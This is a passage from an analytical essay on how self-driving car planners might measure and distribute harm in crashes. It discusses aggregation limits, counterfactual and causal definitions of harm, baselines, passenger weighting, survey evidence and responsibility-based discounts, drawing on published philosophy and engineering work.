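Whatever the scale, a planner can add up everyone's harm and choose the trajectory with the smallest total, but that total can fall while harm to some people rises. Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, modified the Munich planner and ran both versions through 2,000 simulated scenarios. Total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to vulnerable road users, a group that includes pedestrians and cyclists, rose from 3.11 to 3.45.

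Wei and Wang suggest that the weight on their new cost term, which penalises a high total, may explain the rise. But they changed the forecasting network at the same time and give no margins of error, so the rise could have another cause or be due to chance.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) propose a partial remedy. They would add a penalty to the total whenever a policy's average harm to some group exceeds its average harm to everyone by more than a set margin. Somebody would have to list the groups in advance and choose the penalty and the margin.

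Some harms perhaps shouldn't go into the total. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or run an equal risk of causing a rockslide that would destroy a thousand parked cars but hurt nobody. If the injury costs $1 million and each car $20,000, the cars come to $20 million, and a driver who minimised the total cost would endanger the cyclist. Kauppinen thinks the driver should risk the rockslide instead.

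Kauppinen's principle, Minimize Relevant Harms, is to minimise "the sum of morally relevant expected harms", other things being equal. A harm is relevant only if the claim it gives someone is strong enough compared with the competing claims. No car owner's claim is nearly as strong as the cyclist's, so the thousand cars are not counted. Kauppinen draws on the philosophers Alex Voorhoeve and T. M. Scanlon, who argue for limits on adding up small claims against a large one. Harms of similar weight still add up, so a driver who must run over either one innocent person or three should steer towards the one.

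A planner that ignores property avoids the case of the parked cars, but the same problem arises with injuries. A thousand sprained wrists might never outweigh a death, while a thousand lost legs might. Kauppinen accepts that his principle needs difficult judgements about which harms are comparable, and he doesn't try to make it more precise. An engineer would have to, and under any sharp threshold, enough injuries just above it could together outweigh a death, while no number of injuries just below it could.

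Small probabilities make this harder. In Francis and Karhu's aspirin example, people put one life above any number of headaches, yet accept some traffic deaths for the sake of headache tablets. Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross that adds a third judgement. If five million people each drive out for tablets at a one-in-a-million risk of death, the headaches seem worse than the risk. But the combined risk also seems worse than one death, because it kills five people on average. The three judgements form a circle, so no utility function can reproduce them all.

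Beckers and colleagues deny that there is a circle. They think people treat the familiar risk of driving as practically zero but exaggerate a frightening new risk, such as the poisonous gas in Norcross's comparison with one death. They propose adjusting each probability to reflect this before multiplying it by the harm. They apply this to a driverless car that has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. If a safe, fast trip is worth 1, a safe, slow one 0.9 and death −1,000,000, the slow car has an expected utility of about 0.4 and the fast one about 0. In the example, most people still prefer the fast car, and treating the tiny probabilities as zero reproduces their preference.

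This is a plausible description of how people think but much weaker as advice to a manufacturer, because over a billion trips the fast cars would kill about 1,000 people and the slow ones about 500. Beckers and colleagues suspect that some of the neglect is reasonable, since people accept higher risks from activities they see as part of normal life. That would be a reason to give mobility more weight in the utility function, where everyone can see it, but not to ignore 500 deaths.

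### Harmed compared with what?

The scales above measure how badly off people end up. Harming someone usually means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A surgeon who amputates a trapped driver's leg to save her life leaves her with a grave injury, but many people would hesitate to say that he harmed her overall.

Philosophers call the standard view the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms a person if they would have been better off had it not happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a quantity that an AI system could calculate. They compare what happens to a person after an action *a* with what would have happened to the same person, in the same circumstances, after some default action *ā*:

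$$h(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; U_{\bar{a}} - U_a\right)\right]$$

*U* is the person's utility, and E is the average over everything the agent is uncertain about. The maximum ensures that only losses count, so a gain in one possible situation cannot cancel a loss in another.

Their main example compares two medical treatments, but it also applies to a car. A pedestrian has stepped into the road, and the car has a 50% chance of killing him if it holds its course. Braking saves him in 60% of cases, and in the other 40% the road is so slippery that braking makes no difference. Swerving saves him in 80% of cases, but in the other 20% he jumps the same way and the car kills him, whether or not it would have missed him on its old course.

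Braking and swerving each kill the pedestrian 20% of the time, so a function that counts only deaths rates them equally. But if holding course is the default, braking does no harm, because every pedestrian who dies after it would have died anyway. Swerving has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the pedestrians it kills would have lived if the car had held course. Its death rate is still no higher than braking's because it saves more of the pedestrians who would otherwise have died.

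Now suppose that swerving kills the pedestrian in only 18% of cases. A car that maximises expected utility would swerve, because swerving scores −0.18 and braking scores −0.20. A car that minimises harm would brake, because the harm is 0 for braking and 0.09 for swerving. Richens and colleagues propose a compromise, a harm-penalised utility that subtracts *λ* times the harm from the ordinary utility, where *λ* measures how averse the agent is to causing harm. In this case, the car brakes if *λ* is above about 0.22.

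Harm aversion differs from the risk aversion that Thoma discusses. A risk-averse agent tries to avoid uncertain outcomes, whatever the source of the uncertainty, but a harm-averse agent tries to avoid only the losses that its own choice would cause. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant that manages a volatile investment. An assistant that penalises variance would shrink or even cancel the investment rather than make a trade that added a guaranteed $10, because the trade leaves the variance unchanged. A harm-averse assistant has no such reason to reduce the expected return.

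Crash statistics alone cannot separate harmful manoeuvres from harmless ones, because nobody can observe the same pedestrian both with and without the swerve. A designer needs a causal model of what would have happened. Adding a fixed penalty for swerving does not remove this need, because the objective would still depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any such objective, under fairly mild conditions, the effects of actions could change so that maximising it leads to needless harm, meaning that another action would do less harm with at least as high an expected utility. Retraining the agent on the same objective does not fix this. The theorem shows that such a change is possible, but not how likely it is on real roads.

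### Causes, alternatives and the case of Bob

The counterfactual account has trouble with cases in which one cause preempts another. If Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him, the heart attack leaves him no worse off, yet it plainly harmed him. The account also struggles to distinguish harm from a failure to benefit. If I keep my golf clubs instead of giving them to you, you are worse off than you might have been, but I haven't harmed you. The philosopher Ben Bradley found the notion of harm such a jumble that he proposed replacing it.

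In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) try to repair the counterfactual account of harm with two conditions. An action harms a person if the outcome is worse for them than a default level of well-being, and if taking that action instead of some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. Their test for causation can hold some facts fixed while changing the action. If Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him, the test can hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack counts as a cause of his death.

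They apply the definition to a self-driving car on a motorway that detects a stationary car ahead. The system allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but the car would hit the stationary one in eight. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the crash would have. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

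Suppose the car's only alternative to steering into the fence was to do nothing. On the counterfactual account, the car did not harm Bob, because doing nothing would have left him worse off. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed that Bob's car never hit the stationary one, so without the fence he would have been unhurt. If being unhurt is the default, the car harmed him. They call a harm strict only if the alternative would not actually have turned out worse, so the manufacturer can argue that the car harmed Bob but was right to do so. Bob replies that if the car had warned him, he could have swerved round the obstacle. If he is right, adding a warning to the car's options makes the harm strict. The definition cannot settle this dispute, but it shows that the two sides disagree about which options the car had.

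*Quantifying Harm* extends the definition to amounts. If *u* is the utility of what happened, *u′* the utility of the better outcome and *d* the default, then

$$\text{harm} = \max\left(0,\; \min(d,\, u') - u\right)$$

and where there are several alternatives, the largest value counts. Bob's harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the default were 0.5, it would be zero.

Richens and colleagues object that this definition counts too many cases as harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot if the officer on the bank attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But the first sniper did not shoot, and if we hold that fact fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues handle cases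 like Batman's by choosing which causal paths to include in the comparison. Beckers and colleagues complain that this gives the modeller too much freedom, since there is no principled way to choose them.

### Choosing a baseline

Both definitions need a baseline, either a default action or a default level of well-being. The table gives the total expected harm in the crossing case for three baselines.

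| Option | Default: everyone unhurt | Default: braking in lane | Default: hitting the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Swerve to the pavement | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Swerve into the barrier | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

A car that minimises harm swerves to the pavement under the first baseline, brakes under the second and hits the barrier under the third. Under the first baseline, harm equals expected deaths, because each person who might die would have been safe under some other option. Even the compromise that Richens and colleagues propose depends heavily on the baseline. If braking is the default, their harm-penalised utility favours braking whenever *λ* is above one third.

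Beckers and colleagues complain that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent that performs the default never counts as harming anyone, whatever happens next. The zeros in the table illustrate this problem. If the default is to give no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody does no harm by this measure. A manufacturer that made braking in lane the default could say that its cars never harm anyone by braking.

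Richens and colleagues reply that harm is always relative to a comparison, just as researchers measure a drug's effect against a placebo or another drug. The natural comparison is the standard treatment if a doctor neglects a patient, and no treatment if we want to know whether a drug is dangerous in itself. They offer no general method for choosing the comparison, and neither do Beckers and colleagues, who regard the flexibility of their default as an advantage. That flexibility seems reasonable for clarifying a dispute after a crash, but it is less help to an engineer, who has to pick one baseline before the car can drive.

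The choice of default well-being can also reverse a decision. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient whose medication keeps her stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery would either restore her to full health, with a utility of 1, or kill her, with a utility of 0. If the chance of death is 10%, surgery has the higher expected utility, 0.9 against 0.5. If the default is full health, surgery also has the lower expected harm, 0.1 against 0.5. But if she has grown used to her condition and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.05, so minimising harm means keeping her on medication.

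Beckers and colleagues also use defaults to explain why a hospital may not kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. If the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, they argue, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. This argument works only if the patients' default is to die of their illnesses. If their default is to stay alive, Beckers and colleagues' formula implies that leaving Billy alone harms five people.

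Defaults can also differ from person to person. On a scale where death is 0 and being unhurt is 1, a designer might set the default at 1 for the person on the pavement and the passenger, but at 0.5 for the two crossers because they stepped out against a red light. The car would then brake, because braking would have an expected harm of 0.20, against 0.30 for the pavement and 0.35 for the barrier. The figure of 0.20 leaves out half of the crossers' loss because the designer decided that they were entitled to less safety, even though it looks like a measurement of harm.

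## How much a passenger's risk counts against a pedestrian's

Nobody in the crossing case has yet counted for more because of being inside the car. A designer can change that by multiplying the passenger's risk by a weight, *w*, before adding it to everyone else's:

$$J = w\,R_{\text{passenger}} + \sum_i R_i$$

The sum covers the people outside the car. If *w* is 1, everyone counts equally. If *w* is 2, the car gives the same weight to a 10% risk to its passenger as to a 20% risk to a pedestrian. If *w* is 0, the passenger's safety doesn't count.

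The harm from braking is 0.40 and the harm from swerving to the pavement is 0.30, whatever the weight *w* on the passenger's risk, because neither endangers the passenger. The weighted harm from the barrier is 0.35*w*, so it is less harmful than the pavement only when *w* is below 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86. If the designer forbids the car to swerve at bystanders, only braking and the barrier remain, and the barrier is less harmful when *w* is below 0.40/0.35, or about 1.14.

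Always putting the passenger first is a much more extreme policy than setting *w* at 1.2 or even 3. Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* describes a cliffside road where a bus with a human driver and 30 passengers has strayed into the path of a self-driving car. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff and killing everyone on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying, and the bus will almost certainly be fine. Staying in lane causes about 28 expected deaths. A car that always put its passenger first would still stay in its lane, whereas a car that counted only deaths, weighted by *w*, would do so only if *w* were above 270.

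### Reasons to favour the passenger

A company owes its customers things it does not owe strangers. Someone who buys a car and puts her children in it might feel betrayed if it drove them into a barrier to save people she had never met. Manufacturers already compete to protect the people inside their cars, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong.

Berkey replies that people have learned to approve of safety features without asking whether they endanger anyone else, because most don't. Steering a danger away from the passenger, however, often moves it to someone else. Large SUVs also protect their occupants but do more damage to the people they hit, and Berkey finds them troubling for the same reason. He also expects self-driving cars to be a luxury at first, in which case favouring their passengers would shift risk from richer to poorer road users. A company's duty to its customer is a good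 reason to fit better airbags, but it seems a much weaker reason to endanger a third party.

A second argument starts from the common view that a human driver, like anyone else, doesn't have to give up her own life to save strangers, even two of them. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that a passenger may see the car as a proxy that acts for her in traffic, and so expect it to favor her and her family. They think some partiality is morally admirable, as long as the passenger's interest is only one consideration among several.

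But the permission belongs to the person who would make the sacrifice, and the engineer who writes the cost function isn't that person. The argument therefore works only if the car acts for its user rather than its maker, and Thoma raises the question of which it acts for in discussing attitudes to risk. A weight is also a poor way to express a permission. A driver who may save herself can refuse to hit the barrier, but it doesn't follow that she may drive at someone on the pavement. Raising *w* increases the penalty for hitting the barrier and leaves the pavement as the option with the lowest penalty. It also prevents the driver from choosing the barrier after all, unless she can adjust the weight herself.

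### Equal weight, or less

The simplest argument for setting *w* at 1 is that a passenger's life is worth as much as a pedestrian's. Berkey also argues from fairness. People rarely know in advance which side of a conflict they will be on, so cars that minimise total harm also tend to even out the risks that vehicle users face over time. One exception is someone who always drives a particular road in the same direction and so is always on the losing side. He holds that cars should spread the risks of the road as equally as possible unless there is a morally compelling reason not to, and he counts reducing total harm as such a reason.

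He thinks there may be another compelling reason when the other party is a pedestrian. Pedestrians impose almost no risk on anyone by using the street, while passengers bring a heavy, fast machine onto it for their own benefit. He finds it plausible that passengers should bear more of the resulting risk where possible. He suggests that it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even if that is the only way to protect several occupants from very serious harm. If so, *w* would have to be well below 1. Some philosophers go further and argue that choosing to ride makes passengers liable to harm.

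The best reply is that passengers vary. A child in the back seat did not choose the trip, and an adult in a driverless car has no more control over it than someone on a bus. Many passengers have also made the road safer, because they would otherwise have driven themselves. Berkey accepts part of this. He thinks that if everyone could afford a self-driving car, users of these cars would have a legitimate claim to some priority over people who still chose to drive. His view could therefore require two different weights for a passenger's risk, one above 1 relative to the driver of an ordinary car and one below 1 relative to a pedestrian.

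Seat belts, airbags and bodywork usually reduce a passenger's risk, but they don't make a given risk matter less. People sometimes cite this protection as another reason for a low weight, but in most planners that would count it twice. Geisslinger and colleagues use separate injury curves for protected and unprotected road users, and the passenger's 0.35 chance of death in the crossing case already accounts for these protections.

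### What people approve of and what they would buy

The most practical argument for favouring passengers is that if people refuse to buy a car that might sacrifice them, they will keep driving themselves, and more people may die.

The best-known evidence for this comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. Science in the Classroom reprints the paper with annotations in *Driving on autopilot*. In 2015 the three researchers ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 US residents, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each.

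| Survey | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved on average |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy the car, if a relative rode with you? | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
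| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points between types of software? | Software that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average agreement below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely would you be to buy the car? | Median of 21 out of 100 if the government required it to minimise deaths, 59 if not |

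Participants approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save many others, and wanted other people to have them, but were less keen to ride in one. Bonnefon and his co-authors call this a social dilemma, because everyone might be safer if all cars minimised deaths, yet each buyer is tempted by a car that protects her. They warn that a law against cars that favour their passengers could delay the switch to self-driving and cause more deaths than it prevented.

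Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each self-driving car prevents 90% of the deaths an ordinary car would cause, and that giving passengers and pedestrians equal weight prevents another 1% of those deaths. If equal weight put off more than about 1 in 90 buyers, more people would die overall.

Berkey agrees that a passenger-first car is better than no self-driving car, but he doubts that those are the only options. A self-driving car that gives everyone equal weight could still be much safer for its passengers than a car they drove themselves, and companies could explain this before giving in to buyers' first reaction. The surveys may also exaggerate buyers' reluctance, since they asked people to imagine dying in a rare kind of crash just before asking whether they would buy the car. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that they measured opinion at the start of a public debate and that it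 may change. Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies giving passengers only the smallest extra weight that would keep people buying, perhaps for only a few years.

The surveys are less informative about which *w* people consider right. Most participants would sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians, which suggests a weight below 10. The low approval for sacrificing one passenger for one pedestrian may not mean that people favor a weight above 1, because they may dislike any car that swerves for no net gain in lives. Participants in the fourth survey also gave few points to software that swerved into one pedestrian to save another, even though no passenger was at stake.

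Later researchers studied dilemmas that involved a risk of harm instead of certain death. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had participants program a car that would either hit five pedestrians or swerve into a wall and endanger its driver. In one experiment, 111 people chose how high the pedestrians' risk of serious injury or death had to be before the car should swerve. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it.

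This is less generous to the pedestrians than it sounds, because there were five of them. If the driver's risk is 50%, a car with *w* at 1 should swerve once each pedestrian's risk passes 10%. A threshold of 40% would imply a weight of 4. The average is also hard to interpret as anyone's weight, because it includes people who always protected one side, and the researchers recorded their thresholds as 0 or 100.

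Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether people use a fixed weight. The driver and the pedestrians faced the same risk, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Someone with a fixed *w* would make the same choice at every level of risk, because the expected injuries on both sides rise in proportion. The 94 participants instead became less willing to swerve as the risk rose.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that owners face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. They expected owners to choose to protect themselves, and wanted an outside institution to impose a common setting. De Melo and his co-authors also tested this prediction in an experiment with 200 people. Participants swerved more often when told that most others had done so, but many still swerved when told that most had not. If real buyers behave similarly,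 the reluctance that Bonnefon and his co-authors found could weaken once impartial cars became normal.

Surveys about ordinary traffic ask people about a much smaller sacrifice. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared how almost 11,000 people in eight countries wanted cars to distribute risk. Preferences were strikingly similar across cultures, and in every country the vast majority did not simply minimise the probability of an accident. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* reports researchers' conclusion that ordinary road users would accept a higher risk of collision, even for themselves, so that an accident would involve fewer people. On most trips, what *w* controls is much closer to accepting a slightly riskier lane position than to agreeing to die.

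### Ethical Valence Theory

With any fixed weight, a large enough benefit to pedestrians can outweigh a passenger's loss. Evans and colleagues instead propose Ethical Valence Theory, which uses ranks and thresholds. In this theory, everyone on the road has a claim not to be harmed by the car, and the claim is stronger the worse their injuries would be. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it for the car to protect someone like them.

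A person's claim and valence can differ, since an older person's frailty strengthens the claim while a public preference for saving the young lowers the valence. The designers then choose a moral profile, the rule the car uses to combine claims and valences.

The procedure starts only in an emergency. The car checks every available action against three duties, which are to protect its passengers, protect everyone else and obey traffic rules. If some action satisfies all three, the ordinary planner carries on. If none does, the car calculates the harm each action could do to each person by multiplying the change in velocity by a factor for vulnerability. It then averages this harm over the manoeuvre's possible outcomes. In Evans and colleagues' example, most manoeuvres have an 80% chance of going as planned and a 10% chance of ending slightly to each side.

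The car also checks whether each collision would be severe, using a threshold velocity difference of 6.94 m/s for hitting a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s for a frontal crash. It then applies one of two profiles. Under *risk-averse altruism*, it protects the person with the highest valence unless that would put its passengers at severe risk, in which case it protects the passengers. Under *threshold egoism*, it protects its passengers unless that would put someone with a higher valence at severe risk, in which case it protects that person.

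In the example, the self-driving car has to hit another car, a pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian is under 18 and has the highest valence, and the self-driving car's own passengers have the lowest.

| Car's initial speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

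At the higher speed, hitting the wall would be severe for the passengers, so the altruistic car aims at the pedestrian to protect them. The passengers' expected harm is 2.46 if the car aims at the pedestrian and 12.64 if it aims at the wall. The egoistic car hits the wall because hitting the pedestrian would be severe. At the lower speed, neither collision passes its severity threshold, so the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian.

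The altruistic profile therefore runs over a young pedestrian at the speed where this is most likely to kill. In terms of *w*, it gives the passengers almost no weight below the threshold and almost unlimited weight above it. Hitting the wall is acceptable at 7.7 m/s but not at 7.9 m/s, a difference that may be smaller than the error in the car's estimate. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that switching from one side to the other may look extreme and that countless compromises are possible. One is to apply the weight to a smooth measure of severity, which avoids the sudden reversal.

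Two of Evans and colleagues' rules can also conflict in the crossing case. If a 0.35 chance of death counts as severe, the altruistic profile rules out the barrier, and the car has to choose between the crossers and the person on the pavement. One rule forbids adding up different people's claims, which favours the person on the pavement, whose risk of 0.30 is higher than either crosser's 0.20. The other gives preference to the group with more high-ranking members, which favours the crossers if all three pedestrians have the same rank.

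The ranks are controversial. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving rejected any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental constitution, a rule that would exclude the ranking in the example. Evans and colleagues suggest that ranking road users by type, such as pedestrian or cyclist, might still be acceptable. They offer the theory as a framework that can accommodate different moral positions, and leave the choice of ranks and profile to others.

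### Three weights in simulation

The simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues in effect compared three very different weights. Their altruistic setting minimises only the risk to others (*w* = 0), their collective setting minimises the average risk (*w* = 1), and their egoistic setting gives the risk to others no weight. The weights apply to road users, not individual people, so a full bus counts the same as a car with only a driver.

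The collective car took on less than 9% more risk than the egoistic one, while the risk to each of the others fell by up to 22%. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car at considerably more risk without consistently making the others much safer than the collective setting did. At T-junctions, which made up 547 of the 683 scenarios, the altruistic car drove closer to the nearest vehicle on average (3.6 to 4.0 metres) than the egoistic car did (4.1 metres).

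The collective setting predictably had the lowest total risk, because that is what it minimises. The more useful finding is that the car took on little extra risk compared with how much the risk to others fell. This is some evidence against the fear that an impartial car would constantly sacrifice its passengers. It does not show that 1 is the right weight, and the researchers tested no weights between 0 and 1, the range in which the answer to the crossing case changes.

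Considering other people's risk did not always make the car drive more cautiously. In one merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back when they could not.

This result depends on the earlier simplifications that predictability is set by hand and traffic never reacts. On a real road, a driver might brake when a car pushes into a narrow gap, or speed up to close it, and either response would change everyone's risk.

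The simulations may also understate how differently a crash affects the two parties. The severity model behaved very differently when the researchers switched to the other road user's perspective, so they simplified how it handled speed. They expect a more suitable model to show larger differences. None of the scenarios they describe includes a pedestrian, so the percentages may be a poor estimate of what a passenger would give up to protect one.

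## Whether people who cause a danger should bear more of it

A weight on the passenger's risk depends only on where she is sitting, but a designer might also want the car to consider what people have done. In the crossing case, nobody would be in danger if the two crossers had waited for the green light. A responsibility discount, *r*, is the fraction, from 0 to 1, by which the car reduces the weight of a person's risk because that person helped create the danger. If the discount applies to the crossers, the weighted risk is 0.40 × (1 − *r*) for braking in lane and still 0.30 for swerving to the pavement. These are equal when *r* is 0.25. The car swerves towards the person on the pavement if *r* is smaller and brakes if it is larger.

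### Reckless students and lost runners

Kauppinen defends the idea behind such a discount with a pair of cases. In Reckless, three students racing each other home from a party jump over a wall into a one-way street, in front of a truck that is too close to stop. The driver, Ricky, has a wall on her left, so she can either carry on towards the students or steer onto the footpath, where a man called Sven is walking back to work. Steering at Sven would endanger one person instead of three, but Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong, because the students' recklessness forced the choice on Ricky and Sven should not bear the harm from their fun.

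Lost Runners is set on the same street, but this time three men running the Stockholm marathon have taken a wrong turn because of misleading signs. They have every reason to think the road is closed to traffic, so they pay little attention and jump over a barrier in front of a car. The driver can hit them or steer at Ned, who is again walking back from lunch. Like the students, the runners caused the danger, but they could not have known it. Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards Ned in this case, because the runners were simply unlucky, whereas the students chose to take a risk.

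The comparison supports Kauppinen only if we share both verdicts. Someone who thinks the driver may not steer at Ned either will suspect that Sven is protected for a different reason, because drivers may not turn a danger on a bystander, whoever caused it. German criminal law takes roughly this view. According to *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, even the driver of a full school bus has no justification for running over a pedestrian on the pavement to save everyone on board. Another of Kauppinen's cases, in which two people shove a third into the path of a car because of an insult, helps to separate the two explanations. He thinks the driver should, if possible, turn towards the two who shoved, although this means steering at them and endangers more people. Anyone who agrees must think that responsibility matters in its own right.

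### Liability without blame

Kauppinen's explanation of these verdicts comes from the ethics of self-defence. The philosopher Jeff McMahan holds that people who are morally responsible for an unjust threat to someone else, even without bad intentions, can become liable to harm, meaning that they lose the right not to be harmed in a certain way. In McMahan's most disputed example, a careful driver's well-kept car goes out of control and veers towards a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver to save herself, because the driver chose an activity that he knew could endanger others.

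The students in Reckless threaten nobody, so the theory of self-defence doesn't directly cover them. What they do is create a situation in which someone has to face a risk. Kauppinen sets three conditions for being at least minimally responsible for such a situation:

- The person was in a position to know that the action carried a non-negligible risk of creating it.
- The person could have done something else without unreasonable cost to anyone.
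- The person acted voluntarily.

The lost runners fail the first condition. The students would have failed the second if they had been fleeing a terrorist attack. Someone pushed into the road fails the third.

On this account, a person who meets all three conditions is liable to the harm if a crash is inevitable and someone can shift the risk to them. Kauppinen adds that anyone who can shift risk from people who are not liable to people who are has a duty to do so, ideally in line with how responsible they are, and should never shift it the other way. Other considerations can override this duty, so a driver might not have to steer towards her own reckless child. In the crossing case, the duty rules out steering onto the pavement, assuming the crossers meet the three conditions.

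The argument is about how to share fairly a harm that somebody has to suffer, and it doesn't imply that the students deserve to die. Kauppinen connects it to T. M. Scanlon's view that a rule is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. Everyone has some complaint against a rule that might put them in front of a truck, but the students' complaint is weaker than Sven's because they could easily have avoided the situation and he couldn't.

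This duty is stricter than a discount. With a discount of 0.5, the discounted harm from braking is 0.20 for two crossers but 0.40 for four, and with four the car would again swerve towards the person on the pavement. Kauppinen thinks numbers matter much less once people are liable for a danger. He thinks it permissible to kill three robbers if that is the only way to stop them murdering one innocent person, and that the duty to shift risk takes precedence over minimising harm wherever it applies. He allows exceptions to prevent a catastrophe. An engineer would need to know where the exception starts, because the two approaches give different answers across a wide range of cases between a handful of reckless people and a catastrophe.

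### Is the car's user liable too?

The same reasoning applies to the people inside the car. Kauppinen imagines Jerry, whose well-maintained self-driving car has never hurt anyone. A freak fault sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her, probably killing her, or go into a ravine, probably killing Jerry.

Kauppinen argues that the car should by default put the larger share of this risk on Jerry. Jerry should have known that any car might one day endanger someone, and he chose to use one when he could have managed without it. That makes him liable, but only slightly, because he took every precaution. Janey is not liable at all, since the chance that sunbathing will force a choice like this on anyone is negligible.

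A human driver in Jerry's place might be allowed to save herself, but that permission does not extend to the car's programmer. Kauppinen thinks the programmer, who has no special tie to either person, must direct the risk at Jerry. Owners could choose settings that sacrifice them for others, but not settings that guarantee their own survival at a stranger's expense.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) make the main objection in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, which is about whom to hold responsible after a crash. They point out that the person whose car crashes has done nothing different from other users and is merely unlucky. They are arguing against the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that luck can affect how much blame someone deserves. On Nagel's view, a faultless driver who kills a child has nothing to reproach himself for, while a driver who kills a child when going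 slightly too fast is greatly to blame, even though the child ran out by chance.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no car user is wholly faultless, because driving always puts others at some risk. They find it absurd that the slightest fault should be enough to make an unlucky driver seriously to blame, since every driver who killed someone would then be seriously to blame, however careful. They think users should answer only for the risk they all take, and could do so through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on mileage.

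Kauppinen answers that bad luck can remove blame without removing liability, because somebody has to bear the danger and Jerry's choice helped to create it. Kauppinen also borrows Nyholm's comparison of self-driving car users to managers, who share responsibility for what their staff do.

The two positions can be partly reconciled. Suppose a million people use self-driving cars, and ten emergencies like Jerry's happen every year, each certain to kill someone. If the cars always endanger the user, the average risk to a user is 1 in 100,000 a year, and those who travel more bear more of it. This resembles the insurance scheme, except that users share a risk of death instead of a financial cost. If the cars always endanger the bystander, users create the danger and bear none of it. So even someone who rejects moral luck can accept Kauppinen's default as a way for users to bear a risk they all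 impose.

A harder problem is that some users are not liable. Kauppinen presents user liability as a case that a car could handle without reading minds. But he also says that a driver taking a heart attack victim to hospital is not liable if no other transport is available, because the alternative would be too great a burden. The same goes for a blind commuter with no bus, so a default that treats every occupant as liable will wrong some of them.

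Kauppinen also suggests a lottery to reflect Jerry's low degree of liability. Because only one of the two can bear the danger, the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey. A cost function that discounts harm to Jerry cannot reproduce this, because if the two risks are equal, any discount, even 0.01, sends the car into the ravine every time.

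Geisslinger rejects random choice in planning because the car would sometimes have to drive a trajectory its own cost function ranked worse, which would be hard to justify afterwards. A planner that makes a new plan ten times a second would also have to make the random choice once and remember the result, or the car would swerve back and forth between Jerry and Janey.

### Never being the cause of a crash

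Engineers more often use responsibility to limit what their own car does. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driving-technology company Mobileye set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They start from the fact that no car can be guaranteed never to crash, since a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them drives into it. But the car can avoid causing a crash and allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

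RSS turns the legal duty of care, the duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, into mathematics. It formalises five rules of ordinary driving: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For the first rule, the minimum safe distance between a rear car with speed *v*<sub>r</sub> and a front car with speed *v*<sub>f</sub> is

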